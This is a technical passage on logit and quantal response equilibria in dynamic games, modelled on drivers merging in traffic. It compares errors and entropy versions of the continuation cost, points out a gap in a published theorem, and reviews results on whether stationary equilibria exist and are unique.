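The ECE is a noisy counterpart of feedback Nash equilibrium because its condition applies at every time and state. Player $i$'s average cost at time $t$ depends on the other players' policies at $t$ and on all players' later policies. In principle, one can therefore solve the game backward, as for a feedback Nash equilibrium, but with a logit equilibrium in each one-shot game.

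Given the state, the players' actions are independent, so their joint density is the product $\pi_t^1(a^1\mid s)\,\pi_t^2(a^2\mid s)$. Each policy is still a response to the other, so if the merging driver becomes more aggressive, the follower's whole distribution shifts. In recordings, the two drivers' actions may look strongly correlated because both respond to the same gap, but the correlation should vanish among moments with exactly the same state. Mehr and colleagues contrast this with an earlier method for learning rewards, whose equilibrium allowed correlated actions.

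### Counting one's own later noise

It helps to write the cost of a joint action one step at a time:

$$Q_t^i(s,a)=c^i(s,a)+\mathbb{E}\big[V_{t+1}^i(s_{t+1})\mid s,a\big],\qquad V_{T+1}^i=0.$$

Every version discussed below uses this equation and the exponential density. They differ only in the continuation cost $V^i$.

In the *errors version*, later noise counts only through the costs it causes:

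$$V_t^i(s)=\int \pi_t^i(a\mid s)\,\bar Q_t^i(s,a)\,da .$$

Substituting this repeatedly gives the sum of expected costs in Mehr and colleagues' definition. The idea goes back to the *agent quantal response equilibrium*, which McKelvey and Palfrey (1998) introduced for games with several moves in *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games*. They treat each player as a team of agents, one for each point at which the player may have to move. The agents in a team have the same payoffs but make errors independently. The agent moving now therefore treats the player's later agents much as it treats opponents, anticipating their mistakes but unable to prevent them.

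McKelvey and Palfrey applied the concept to the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to pass or to end the game by taking the larger share of a growing pot. In Goeree and colleagues' example, the first player can take \$4 and leave \$1, and after a pass the second player can take \$8 and leave \$2. When everyone knows which turn is the last, backward induction implies that the first player should take immediately, yet fewer than 10% of first movers do so in the laboratory. An earlier explanation was that some people are altruistic, but agent quantal response equilibrium can account for the data without altruism, because the chance that the other player will pass later, even by mistake, makes passing now more attractive.

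For games with no fixed end, the usual form is a *Markov quantal response equilibrium*. It keeps the errors version of $V^i$ but makes policies depend only on the current state, so the equations lose their time subscripts and a discount factor multiplies the future:

$$Q^i(s,a)=c^i(s,a)+\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[V^i(s')\mid s,a\big].$$

Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo (2010) proposed an early equilibrium of this kind in *Understanding perpetual R&D races*, which reports an experiment on research races with several prizes and no fixed end. In the exact theory, a small change in the parameters determines whether rivals keep competing or one becomes an entrenched leader. Their subjects' strategies were far less sensitive to such changes, as expected if choice probabilities respond gradually to costs.

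In the *entropy version*, players also value the spread of their own later choices:

$$V_t^i(s)=\int \pi_t^i(a\mid s)\,\bar Q_t^i(s,a)\,da-\tau_i\,\mathcal H\big(\pi_t^i(\cdot\mid s)\big)=-\tau_i\log\int e^{-\bar Q_t^i(s,a)/\tau_i}\,da .$$

This is a *soft value*. The two expressions are equal because the logarithm of the logit density is $-\bar Q_t^i/\tau_i$ minus the logarithm of the normalising integral, and averaging the log density over the player's own actions gives the negative entropy.

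We can compare the versions by adding a step before the standoff. In this step, only the merging driver acts, either continuing into the standoff at no immediate cost or dropping back, which costs 1.8 and ends the game. The temperature is 1. Play inside the standoff is the same in every version because there is no later noise to count, but the versions differ in how costly the merging driver expects the standoff to be.

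| What the driver counts | Cost of the standoff | Probability of carrying on |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost, including own errors (errors version) | 2.00 | 45% |
| Cost of the best reply | 1.73 | 52% |
| Expected cost minus entropy (entropy version) | 1.41 | 60% |

The middle row is the *Boltzmann equilibrium*, in which players make errors now but evaluate the future as if they would never make another. People may well think this way about themselves, but it is an odd assumption in a model where everyone has correct beliefs about other people's errors. *Bounded Rationality Equilibrium Learning in Mean Field Games* (Eich, Fabian and colleagues, 2025) compares this equilibrium with the other two in mean field games, which model a population so large that each member responds only to the overall distribution of states.

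### What each version assumes about the player

The errors version suits a driver who knows their foot will sometimes slip and dislikes the consequences. Eich and colleagues describe the players in such an equilibrium as seeing only noisy estimates of the true values and acting on them, and the noise has no value of its own.

To justify the entropy version, we need a reason why a player would want later choices to be spread out. The most natural reason is that precision takes effort, as in Mattsson and Weibull's account of mistakes, so a player saves effort in states where precision is unnecessary. A driver might prefer a wide lane to a narrow one because it demands less concentration, even if the expected damage from steering errors is the same in both. This justifies the entropy version only if the driver foresees the effort and weighs it against collisions and lost time. Eich and colleagues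 list other reasons why researchers add entropy, including easier computation, better exploration during learning, and robustness. These are good reasons for designing an algorithm, but they do not describe how drivers make decisions.

A third account of noise leads to the same formula with perfectly rational players. In *dynamic discrete choice* models, which economists use to estimate costs from data, each player receives a private shock to the payoff of every action just before choosing. *Identification and Estimation of Continuous-Time Dynamic Discrete Choice Games* (Blevins, 2025) describes a version for firms that enter and leave markets. A firm picks the action with the highest sum of immediate payoff, shock and continuation value. Since it knows it will also see its shocks before later choices, it values a future state by the expected maximum of this sum over actions. With Gumbel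 shocks, this expected maximum is the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, which is the soft value expressed in payoffs for a finite set of actions.

The entropy arises because the player chooses an unlikely action only when the shock in its favour is unusually large. For standard Gumbel shocks, the shock to an action with choice probability $p$ averages $0.577-\log p$ when the player chooses that action. One of Blevins's examples is a bus company manager who decides when to replace engines. If the manager replaces an engine 10% of the time in some state, the shock in favour of replacement averages 2.88 when the manager replaces it, and the shock in favour of keeping it averages 0.68 when the manager keeps it. Averaged over both actions, the shock to the chosen action is 0.577 plus the entropy of the manager's choice.

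The constant 0.577 is the mean of a standard Gumbel shock. It cancels if every path through the game contains the same number of choices. It would not cancel in the merging example, because dropping back ends the game while carrying on leads to another choice. The extra draw alone would make the standoff look better by 0.577. Shifting the shocks to have mean zero removes this effect and gives exactly the entropy version.

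The same result holds for continuous actions if the player considers a random scatter of prospects, as in the continuous-choice model of the previous section. The best prospect again has a Gumbel distribution, but its mean contains the logarithm of an integral instead of a sum. The spread of choices is valuable here because it comes from the player using private information. A modeller who adopts this reading should not call the players boundedly rational. Signorino (2003) draws the same distinction for games with several moves, where the noise may come from incomplete information about payoff disturbances or from bounded rationality. Both sources give the same logit probabilities in a one-shot game, but generally not in a game played over time, because mistakes lower a player's future payoff while acting on private information raises it.

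### Extra options and split decisions

Adding bad options to a state can raise its continuation cost in the errors version but lower it in the entropy version. Suppose a gap in traffic leaves a driver only one possible manoeuvre, which costs nothing. The road then widens, adding four clumsy manoeuvres that each cost 2. At $\tau=1$, the driver makes one of the clumsy manoeuvres 35% of the time. In the errors version, the continuation cost of entering the gap rises from 0 to 0.70 because the driver can now make mistakes. In the entropy version, it falls from 0 to −0.43. If the other players' behaviour stays the same, an extra option can never make a state less attractive in the entropy version, however bad the option is. An experiment could test this by adding bad options to the later stage of a decision and measuring whether people avoid that stage more or less.

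The versions also give different results when one decision is split into two. The traveller in the earlier example is indifferent between a train, a red bus and a blue bus. If they choose among all three at once, logit gives each a probability of one third. If they choose between train and bus first and then pick the bus's colour, the errors version gives the train one half and each bus one quarter, since both branches have the same expected cost. The entropy version still gives each one third, because the bus branch's extra entropy of $\log 2$ doubles its odds in the first choice.

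Many game theorists hold that rewriting a decision in this way should make no difference, a view known as the invariance principle. McKelvey and Palfrey point out that their equilibrium systematically violates this principle, and they match its predictions to some findings from experiments by Schotter and colleagues on games that differ only in such inessential ways. When people do respond to how a single decision is divided into stages, the errors version can explain it, unlike the entropy version. A robotics engineer may still prefer a model whose predictions are the same whether a driver first chooses between braking and accelerating or first chooses how hard to do it.

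### One name for different equilibria

Eich and colleagues reserve the name quantal response equilibrium for equilibria of noisy estimates and call the entropy version a regularised equilibrium. Other authors also use the name for the entropy version. Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, define the quantal response equilibrium of a two-player dynamic game by adding entropy to the players' objectives at every step. Their players therefore use soft values, although McKelvey and Palfrey gave the name to equilibria in which entropy has no value. A reader has to check the equation for the continuation cost before comparing results from two papers.

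Even two entropy versions can differ. Liao and colleagues study zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, and keep the game zero-sum after adding entropy, so each player benefits from its own entropy and loses from the opponent's. Savas, Ahmadi and colleagues (2019) use the same kind of objective in *Entropy-Regularized Stochastic Games*. They add entropy because players may have wrong information about how the environment responds to actions, for example if it has changed since their last surveillance mission. A player who randomises more relies less on a model that may be out of date.

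In a one-shot game, a player cannot affect the opponent's entropy, so it has no influence on the player's choice. But in a dynamic game, a player can steer towards states where the opponent's entropy is lower. Suppose player 1 makes a costless choice between two final states in which only player 2 acts, and player 1's expected cost is the same in both. If players value only their own entropy, player 1 chooses each state equally often. Under the objective used in Savas et al. and Liao et al., player 1 more often chooses the state where player 2's entropy is lower.

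### The theorem linking the ECE to Nash equilibrium

Mehr and colleagues present their first theorem as the bridge between the ECE and Nash equilibrium. It states that a set of policies is an ECE of a game if and only if it is a feedback Nash equilibrium of a second game with costs

$$\tilde c^i(s,a)=c^i(s,a)-\tau_i\,\mathcal H\big(\pi^i(\cdot\mid s)\big).$$

If this were right, noisy players would behave exactly like perfectly rational players who also enjoy randomising.

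The theorem is correct for a one-step game but false as stated for longer games, because the definition of the ECE uses the errors version of the continuation cost and the second game uses the entropy version. The mistake is in the first backward step of the proof. The proof correctly shows that the best policy at the last step of the second game is the exponential density. At time $T-1$, it then replaces the immediate cost plus the soft value of the last step by $\bar Q_{T-1}^i$, which by definition contains the expected *cost* of the last step. The soft value and the expected cost differ by the entropy of the player's last choice.

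A game with one player and two steps shows that the gap matters. The first action is a number between −1 and 1 and costs nothing. If it is negative, the player reaches a gentle state, where the last action $a$ costs $a^2/2$. If it is positive, the player reaches a steep state, where the last action costs $9a^2/2$. At $\tau=1$ the last action has a normal distribution in both states:

| | Gentle state | Steep state |
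|---|---|---|
| Cost of the last action | $a^2/2$ | $9a^2/2$ |
| Standard deviation of the last action | 1 | 1/3 |
| Expected cost | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Entropy of the last action | 1.42 | 0.32 |
| Soft value | −0.92 | 0.18 |

The same squared error causes nine times as much loss in the steep state as in the gentle one, but the average squared error is one ninth as large, so the expected loss is the same in both states. Under the definition of the ECE, the player therefore chooses the first action uniformly and reaches each state half the time. The soft values differ by $\log 3\approx1.10$, so in the second game the player chooses the gentle state with odds of 3 to 1.

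The ECE is therefore not a Nash equilibrium of the second game. In that game, switching from even odds to odds of 3 to 1 lowers the player's total cost, after subtracting both entropies, from −1.06 to −1.21. Mehr and colleagues assume bounded costs, and limiting the last action to between −10 and 10 satisfies that assumption without visibly changing these numbers.

The two versions disagree more as the game gets longer. If the player had to act ten times in the chosen state, with the same cost each time, the errors version would still give even odds, while the entropy version would give $3^{10}$, or about 59,000 to 1. The length of a time step also matters. If a modeller halves both the step and the cost of each step, the cost per second stays the same, but the same stretch of time contains twice as many entropy terms, which squares the odds.

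Both the 2021 preprint and the 2023 journal version contain the error. The preprint by Mehr and colleagues calls the quantity in the proof a "cost-to-go". The journal version renames it a "soft cost-to-go" and interprets the second game's players as exploratory agents, but leaves the definition of $Q$ unchanged. Both versions also omit the minus sign before the logarithm of the integral. Taken literally, the printed formula would make players seek high future costs. This is clearly a misprint, because the algorithm the paper later derives for linear-quadratic games has the correct sign.

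Putting soft values into $Q$ and restoring the minus sign repairs the theorem, and the proof then works whenever the integrals are finite. Mehr and colleagues probably intended this, since they present the ECE as an extension of the maximum-entropy model of a single decision maker. In that model, when the player's actions fully determine the next state, the probability of a whole path is proportional to $\exp(-\text{total cost}/\tau)$. The soft values produce this formula because they cancel between successive steps. The errors version does not produce it in general, as the two-step example shows.

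Their psychological motivation supports the opposite choice, because it includes actions the person didn't intend, and someone whose foot slips gains nothing from the slip. Given that motivation, the better fix is to keep the definition and drop the general link to the second game.

### When the versions agree

The two versions give the same policies if, at each time, the entropy of each player's policy is the same in every state. Suppose player $i$'s entropy at time $k$ is always $h_k^i$. Moving from the errors version to the entropy version then changes the average cost to

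$$\bar Q_t^i(s,a)-\tau_i\sum_{k=t+1}^{T}h_k^i .$$

The subtracted sum does not depend on the action, so it cancels from the numerator and denominator of the exponential density. The same policies therefore satisfy the ECE condition with either continuation cost.

Linear-quadratic-Gaussian games meet this condition. In the equilibrium that Mehr and colleagues derive for them, each policy is a normal distribution whose mean varies with the state and whose covariance depends only on time. Its entropy is therefore the same in every state, so the flaw in the theorem does not affect their exact solution for these games.

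For games with finitely many actions, Eich and colleagues prove that the errors version results from a first-order approximation to the soft value. The approximation amounts to replacing the entropy of each later policy with $\log n$, its maximum for $n$ actions. This is exact when later choices are uniform, and it leaves the policies unchanged when the entropy of later choices is the same in every state. In a sequential version of rock-paper-scissors, they found that the errors, Boltzmann and entropy equilibria coincide at very low and very high temperatures but give different probabilities for the first move at intermediate temperatures.

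The two versions can still disagree at low temperatures. In the two-step example, the entropy version gives odds of 3 to 1 at every temperature, because the difference in soft values is proportional to $\tau$ and the exponential rule divides it by $\tau$. The errors version always gives even odds. As the noise vanishes, both versions approach exact optimisation, since either state is then optimal, but they converge to different Nash equilibria.

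Limits on actions can also make the versions predict different behaviour, even when the cost function has the same curvature everywhere. Suppose the best braking force is in the middle of the available range in one state and at full braking in another, and the cost of missing it is the same quadratic function of the error in both. If the range is wide compared with the noise, the braking force follows a full bell curve in the first state and half of one in the second. The average squared error is the same in both states, and so is the expected cost of errors, but the entropy is lower by $\log 2$ in the second. A driver choosing between the two states at the previous step would pick each half the time in the errors version, but would favour the first by 2 to 1 in the entropy version.

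## Checking that an equilibrium exists and is unique

A game may have no set of policies that meets the conditions of a definition such as the ECE, or it may have several. Either would be a problem when fitting a model to recorded merges. If the game has no equilibrium, a program that searches for one will fit the model with policies that are not an equilibrium. If it has more than one, the same cost functions can predict different kinds of traffic.

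Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that finite two-player zero-sum games with discounting have stationary equilibria, and A. M. Fink extended the result in 1964 to any number of players and any costs. In a finite game, a stationary policy is a finite list of probabilities, one for each action in each state. The set of such lists is *compact*, meaning that every sequence in it has a subsequence that converges to a member of the set. The best replies to any list form a convex set, and they don't jump when the list changes slightly. A fixed-point theorem then guarantees that the players have policies that are each a best reply to the others'.

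### Games with no stationary equilibrium

With a continuum of states, a discounted game may have no stationary equilibrium. Levy (2013) constructed such a game, using payoffs rather than costs, in *Discounted Stochastic Games with No Stationary Nash Equilibrium*. Finitely many players take turns choosing L or R. The state consists of whose turn it is and an infinite sequence of +1s and −1s. After each turn, either the game ends or the sequence loses its first entry and the next player moves.

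A player earns 1, after discounting, if the next player plays L. Continuing is therefore worth $p$, the probability that the next player plays L. The first entry of the sequence determines the alternative:

| First entry | Playing L | Playing R |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | continue, worth $p$ | end the game, worth 0.3 |
| −1 | end the game, worth 0.7 | continue, worth $p$ |

There are enough players that a player's own next turn is too far away to matter. If the next player is almost certain to play a particular action, L or R, the current player prefers the same action after +1 and the other action after −1.

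In a stationary equilibrium, the action would therefore depend on whether the number of −1s in the rest of the sequence is odd or even. But an infinite sequence generally has infinitely many −1s, so their number is neither. Levy derives a contradiction by treating the entries as independent coin flips and letting $A$ be the set of sequences after which a given player mostly plays L. Changing any one entry reverses the action, so $A$ has probability one half. Swapping two entries changes either none or two of them, so it does not change the action. By the Hewitt–Savage zero-one law, however, any set unaffected by such swaps has probability 0 or 1.

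The game has an equilibrium with memory. The first player plays L, and everyone afterwards copies or reverses the previous player's action according to the entry that has just dropped off. Stationary policies cannot do this because they ignore history. Levy also proved that the game has no stationary epsilon-Nash equilibrium for small epsilon, and that small changes to its payoffs, transitions and discount factor do not create one.

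In that game the current state and action fully determine the next state. Levy's paper contained another example, meant to show that random transitions do not solve the problem, but Andrew McLennan found a serious error in it. The *Corrigendum* by Levy and McLennan (2014) explains the error and gives a new example by Levy that establishes the same claim. The example with deterministic transitions remains valid.

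In the replacement, the state is a number between 0 and 1, and at each step the game either ends or jumps to a random point further right. The proof uses two of the eight players and, for each state, sums what each of them expects to earn in all the states to its right. In a stationary equilibrium, the other players' behaviour would always push this pair of totals back towards zero as one moves left. Both totals are zero at the right-hand end, so they would have to stay at zero. This is impossible because at least one of the two players earns a payoff well away from zero in every state. The payoffs include a function as jagged as the path of a particle in Brownian motion, which rules out ties that would break the argument.

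This failure is milder than that of the deterministic game. The replacement's transitions are all *absolutely continuous* with respect to one fixed distribution, meaning that any set of states with probability zero under that distribution is reached with probability zero. Levy notes that earlier work had shown that games with this property have stationary epsilon-Nash equilibria for every positive epsilon.

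### Where the fixed-point proof breaks

Saldi, Arslan and Yüksel (2024), in *General-Sum Markov Games with Borel Spaces*, identify two obstacles to extending Fink's proof. One is the lack of a suitable notion of convergence for policies. Suppose the state $s$ is a number between 0 and 1, and let policy $\pi_k$ be "go if the $k$-th binary digit of $s$ is 1, and yield otherwise". As $k$ grows, the policy alternates between going and yielding on ever narrower intervals of states. Averaged over any fixed interval, it approaches "go with probability one half".

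If both drivers in the earlier go-or-yield table follow $\pi_k$, they always do the same thing. Half the time they both go, at a cost of 10 each, and half the time they both yield, at a cost of 2 each, so the average cost is 6 for every $k$. In the apparent limit, each driver goes independently with probability one half, and the average cost is $(10+0+1+2)/4 = 3.25$. The policies therefore converge under this notion of convergence, but their costs do not converge to the cost of the limit. A stricter notion, which requires the policies to become close in every state at once, would keep the costs continuous. But then no subsequence of $\pi_1,\pi_2,\dots$ converges, because any two of these policies choose different actions in some states, so the set of policies is no longer compact.

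One can search for continuation costs instead of policies, but the set of equilibrium costs need not be convex. In the go-or-yield table, the Nash equilibrium costs are (0, 1), (1, 0) and about (1.82, 1.82). If players use the first two equilibria on alternating thin strips of states, the average cost can come close to (0.5, 0.5), which no single equilibrium gives. Logit choice doesn't remove this problem. At $\tau = 1$ the table has three logit equilibria, with expected costs of about (0.24, 1.12), (1.12, 0.24) and (2.00, 2.00), and the average of the first two is again not an equilibrium cost.

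### Repairs that add randomness to the state

A traffic light would fill the gap between (0, 1) and (1, 0). If it gives each driver priority half the time and both obey it, each has an expected cost of 0.5, and neither gains by disobeying. Several existence theorems rely on such a *public randomisation device*, a random signal that everyone sees and that has no other effect on the game. The result is a correlated equilibrium, since the drivers' actions are correlated when the state excludes the signal.

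Duggan (2012), in *Noisy Stochastic Games*, proved that an equilibrium still exists when the signal also affects costs and transitions. The state must include a noise component that takes no single value with positive probability, and the previous state and actions must not affect this component directly. A demand shock that both firms in a market observe before setting prices could be such a component. Public randomisation is the special case in which the noise affects neither costs nor transitions.

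*Stationary Markov Perfect Equilibria in Discounted Stochastic Games* (He and Sun, 2017) generalised this with a condition called a *coarser transition kernel*. Let $q(s'\mid s,a)$ be the density of the next state. The condition requires $q$ to depend on only part of the information in $s'$, and continuous randomness to remain in $s'$ once that part is known. For example, if $s'=(h,r)$ and the density depends on $h$ alone, players can use $r$ as a shared signal to coordinate their actions, like a traffic light. Averaging over $r$ fills the gaps between equilibrium costs, which restores the missing convexity.

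Their theorem also covers densities that are finite sums in which each term is a coarse function times a fixed one. This lets the shocks depend on discrete past choices. One of their applications is a game with a stationary equilibrium in which two firms choose prices from a finite list, and the distribution of the next demand shock depends on those prices and on which firms were free to change theirs.

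The merging game with Gaussian gusts does not meet the condition. The density of the next positions and speeds is a Gaussian whose mean changes continuously with the drivers' actions, so it depends on every coordinate of the next state. The game would meet the condition with an added random signal that both drivers can see and that their earlier driving cannot affect.

Private noise in what players observe can also help ensure that an equilibrium exists. In *Dynamic Games with Noisy Informational Asymmetries*, Fabbri and Moroni (2024) study players who each observe the state with their own noise. They prove that stationary equilibria exist if the players' signals satisfy a form of absolute continuity across players and periods. Their theorem allows only countably many actions, so a modeller would have to round accelerations to a grid. Their game also differs from the ECE, where both drivers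 know the state exactly.

Saldi and colleagues show that finite grids yield epsilon-Nash equilibria under fairly weak conditions, so a modeller who can accept an approximate equilibrium can make weaker assumptions.

### What noisy choice contributes

In a one-shot game, logit choice makes it easier to prove that an equilibrium exists. Suppose action sets are compact and payoffs are continuous. The probability distributions over actions then form a compact, convex set, and expected payoffs change continuously with the opponents' distributions. The logit rule gives exactly one response to these payoffs, and the response changes continuously with them. A fixed-point theorem therefore gives a logit equilibrium without showing that best-reply sets are convex.

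Payoffs do not have to be continuous. If they are bounded with range $D$, every logit density with respect to the base measure lies between $e^{-D/\tau}$ and $e^{D/\tau}$. Such densities cannot concentrate on a point, so if their averages over every set of actions converge, the expected payoff of each action also converges, even when the payoff function has jumps. The fixed-point argument then works as before. A Nash equilibrium may not exist in such a game, because a player may be able to approach the best payoff without reaching it. The logit rule only involves an integral over actions, so it does not require a best action to exist.

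This is especially useful when one works backward from a fixed last step. The one-shot equilibria chosen for the different states must form a function of the state that can be averaged, and a *measurable selection* theorem guarantees that they can be chosen this way. Ulrich Rieder used this method to prove that finite-horizon games with continuous states have Nash equilibria. As Saldi and colleagues explain, Rieder needed the probability of reaching any given set of states to change continuously with the actions, because the continuation costs that the selection produces can jump from one state to the next. If braking slightly harder were certain to move the car across such a jump, the cost of braking would jump too.

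Logit choice makes this condition unnecessary. If costs are bounded and the base measure is a probability distribution, the one-shot argument applies at every step, even with deterministic transitions. The merging game therefore has a finite-horizon ECE when accelerations and costs are bounded. Fabbri and Moroni cite a two-period game by Christopher Harris and colleagues that has compact action sets but no subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning one that remains an equilibrium after every first-period outcome. The logit version of that game has an equilibrium at every positive temperature. The argument does not cover linear-quadratic games because their costs are unbounded. Whether an equilibrium exists in those games depends on whether a set of matrix equations, the Riccati equations, has a suitable solution.

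### Games without a last step

Without a last step, we cannot work backward to find an equilibrium, and smooth responses alone do not guarantee one, as Levy's deterministic game shows. Suppose its players follow the logit rule at $\tau = 0.05$ and account for their own later noise, as in the errors version. If the next player plays L at least half the time, a player who sees +1 gains at least 0.2 from L and plays it at least 98% of the time. If the next player plays L at most half the time, the same holds for a player who sees −1. So for any given state, at least one of the two states that can lead to it has a nearly certain action.

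If the next player chooses some action with probability 98%, the current player's preferred action is better by at least 0.28, so they choose it more than 99% of the time. Levy's argument then shows that one action is nearly certain in almost every state, and that which action it is would have to depend on whether an infinite number of −1s is odd or even. The game therefore has no stationary logit equilibrium at this temperature.

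This conflicts with a claim by Pham, Tran and colleagues (2026), who simulate traffic in *EvoQRE* by modeling drivers with the errors version of a stationary logit equilibrium. They state in a lemma that such an equilibrium exists at every temperature if the state and action sets are compact and the rewards and transitions are continuous. In the proof, they use convergence that is uniform across states and claim that the set of policies is then compact. The policies based on binary digits are a counterexample to this claim. Tychonoff's theorem, which they cite, gives compactness only for the weaker notion in which policies converge separately in each state.

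Another step of the proof fails. It bounds the change in expected costs by the *total variation distance* between policies, the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of actions. This distance need not shrink when policies converge in the sense the proof uses. For example, a policy of braking at exactly $1+1/k$ converges to one of braking at exactly 1 as $k$ grows, but the distance between them is always 1, the largest possible value.

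Whether the lemma is false depends on what "continuous transitions" means. If it means only that a small change in the state and action moves the next state slightly, Levy's game satisfies all the assumptions and is a counterexample. If it means that the transitions must have a continuous density, as they do with Gaussian disturbances, Levy's game doesn't qualify, and the lemma may be true but remains unproved. The simulator does not depend on the lemma, because its results come from running an algorithm and comparing the output with recorded traffic.

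A sound proof is possible under stronger assumptions, namely that all transitions have densities with respect to one fixed distribution of states, and that the one-shot game in each state has exactly one logit equilibrium, whatever the continuation costs. One can then look for a fixed point among continuation-cost functions instead of policies, counting a sequence of them as convergent if its averages over every set of states converge. Bounded functions form a compact set under this definition. Because transitions have densities, the expected continuation cost of each action converges too. The unique one-shot equilibrium in each state therefore varies continuously with the continuation costs, and so do the new continuation costs it produces. The Schauder–Tychonoff fixed-point theorem completes the proof.

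This covers games in which only one player acts in each state, zero-sum games, and games at high enough temperatures. It does not cover two drivers who act simultaneously at a low temperature, because their one-shot game can have several equilibria. He and Sun's method should extend to logit equilibria if the drivers also share a suitable random signal. Without such a signal, no published theorem appears to guarantee a stationary logit equilibrium at every temperature for several players and a continuum of states. *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization* (2026) has the closest result. It proves, under regularity assumptions, that an equilibrium exists at every positive temperature for a single decision maker whose preferences change over time. The players in that game are the person's present and future selves, and only one of them acts at a time.

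### Uniqueness at high temperature

More noise makes players respond less to each other, and with enough noise only one equilibrium remains. Suppose a one-shot game has $N$ players and each player's payoffs have a range of at most $D$. When the players' distributions change, let $m$ be the largest change in any one player's distribution, measured in total variation distance.

- The joint distribution of a player's $N-1$ opponents changes by at most $(N-1)m$. The expected payoff of each action therefore changes by at most $(N-1)Dm$, and the difference between two actions' payoffs by at most $2(N-1)Dm$.
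- With two actions, the logit probability $p$ of one of them changes at a rate of $p(1-p)/\tau$ as the payoff difference changes, and this rate is never above $1/(4\tau)$. The same bound holds for any number of actions and for continuous ones.

Multiplying the two bounds shows that each player's response changes by at most

$$\frac{(N-1)D}{2\tau}\,m .$$

If $\tau > (N-1)D/2$, this is smaller than $m$, so the response is a *contraction*, meaning it brings any two sets of distributions closer together. There cannot be two different equilibria, because the response would leave both unchanged and so could not bring them closer together. Repeated responses also converge to the equilibrium from any starting point. Pham and colleagues state a bound on the logit response that is twice as large, which would give the condition $\tau > (N-1)D$.

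The condition can be much stricter than necessary. In the go-or-yield table, $D=10$ and $N=2$, so it guarantees a unique equilibrium above $\tau = 5$, but solving the equations directly shows that the symmetric equilibrium is the only one above $\tau \approx 2.45$. In the Cournot game, where payoffs range from −1 to 0.25, the condition requires $\tau > 0.625$, but the logit equilibrium is unique at every temperature. If one firm raises its mean output, the other lowers its own by less than half as much, so the firms' responses to each other always form a contraction.

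For a game with a last step, checking the condition at each step is enough, with $D$ as the range of the total remaining cost. In the errors version, $D$ is at most the number of steps left times the range $R$ of the cost per step. The average on-ramp merge lasts 63 steps of 0.1 seconds each. At $\tau=1$, the condition guarantees uniqueness for two drivers only if $R$ is below 2/63, or about 0.03.

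In a game that never ends, a change in policies also changes all later costs. Following this effect through the discounted sum for the errors version gives the condition

$$\tau > \frac{(N-1+\beta)\,R}{2(1-\beta)^2}.$$

Exactly one stationary equilibrium exists above this temperature. The proof does not require a density, continuity or a compact state space, because a contraction on policies has a fixed point even without compactness. It therefore applies to Levy's game, which has a unique stationary logit equilibrium at high temperatures and none at $\tau=0.05$.

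The guarantee has little practical use for patient players. With two players, $\beta = 0.9$ and $R=10$, it requires a temperature above 950. Total costs can differ by at most 100 between actions, so at such temperatures players are at most 11% more likely to choose the best action than the worst. If transitions have densities, the earlier fixed-point argument guarantees existence, though not uniqueness, for any temperature above $(N-1)R/(2(1-\beta))$, which is 50 in this example.

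### Zero-sum games

In a two-player zero-sum game, the one-shot logit equilibrium is unique at every positive temperature. Suppose $p$ and $p'$ are both equilibria, and let $u$ be player 1's payoff. Take the logarithm of the logit rule for player 1 in each equilibrium, subtract one from the other, and average over the difference between $p_1$ and $p_1'$. This gives

$$\tau_1\big[D(p_1\|p_1')+D(p_1'\|p_1)\big]=u(p_1-p_1',\,p_2-p_2').$$

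Player 2's payoff is $-u$, so repeating the calculation for player 2 gives the same right-hand side with a minus sign. Adding the two equations makes the right-hand side zero. KL divergences are never negative, so they must all be zero, and the two equilibria are the same.

Savas and colleagues obtain a stronger result for dynamic zero-sum games with finitely many states and actions, using the entropy version. Each step of backward induction multiplies the distance between any two continuation-value functions by at most the discount factor. A discounted game therefore has a single value, and stationary policies achieve it, even if the players' temperatures differ. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* (Ma, 2026) proves that the one-shot logit equilibrium is also unique in many-player games where players interact in pairs and their payoffs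 always sum to zero, although such games can have several Nash equilibria.

### Several equilibria at low temperature

When the players' interests are only partly opposed, a game with several Nash equilibria usually still has several equilibria at low temperatures. At $\tau=1$, the go-or-yield table has two equilibria besides the symmetric one. In each, one driver goes 88% of the time and the other goes about once in 2,000 attempts. If the drivers repeatedly respond to each other's latest policies, a small disturbance moves them away from the symmetric equilibrium and towards one of the lopsided ones.

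Doraszelski and Escobar (2009), in *A Theory of Regular Markov Perfect Equilibria in Dynamic Stochastic Games*, show why this should be typical of finite dynamic games. For almost all payoffs, such a game has finitely many stationary equilibria, and each is the limit of equilibria of games in which players receive ever smaller private payoff shocks. A game with three Nash equilibria will therefore normally have at least three noisy ones when the noise is small.

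Blevins and Jeong (2026), in *Multiplicity and Uniqueness of Equilibria in Continuous-Time Dynamic Discrete Games*, measured how common multiple equilibria are in a model of two firms that enter and leave a market, with logit shocks to their payoffs. They searched for equilibria at more than 100 million combinations of parameters. Most had only one. The share with several was 16% among cases where the market could not profitably support both firms, discount rates were standard, and decisions were not too infrequent. When there were several equilibria, there were usually two stable lopsided ones and an unstable symmetric one, as in the merging table. In the median case with several equilibria, the long-run share of time with both firms in the market differed by 0.128 between equilibria.

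In the errors version, even a game with one player can have several stationary equilibria. Suppose a driver in a queue can leave at a cost of 10, which ends the game, or wait for free and face the same choice at the next step. Let $\tau=1$ and $\beta=0.98$. Waiting forever costs nothing, so a perfect optimiser never leaves. But if the noisy driver expects to leave by mistake soon anyway, waiting saves little, and leaving now is a cheap mistake. The equations have three solutions:

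| Chance of leaving at each step | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| 37% | 9.7 |
| 4.8% | 7.2 |
| 0.005% | 0.02 |

The entropy version's backward step is a contraction when there is only one player, so it has only one solution here, in which the driver almost never leaves. Adding a last step also gives the errors version a unique solution, but that solution depends on the penalty for still being in the queue at the end. If there is no penalty and the last step is distant, the early steps settle at the 0.005% solution. If the penalty is 10, they settle at 37%, however long the queue lasts.

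## Solving linear-quadratic games exactly

When a game has linear dynamics, quadratic costs and a last step, we can find a noisy equilibrium by solving one set of linear equations per time step, working backward from the end. If the disturbances are normally distributed, this is a linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) game. Few real interactions fit this description exactly, but the solution shows precisely what noise does and does not change.

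The state is a column of numbers that moves according to

$$s_{t+1}=As_t+\sum_{j=1}^{N}B^ja_t^j+w_t .$$

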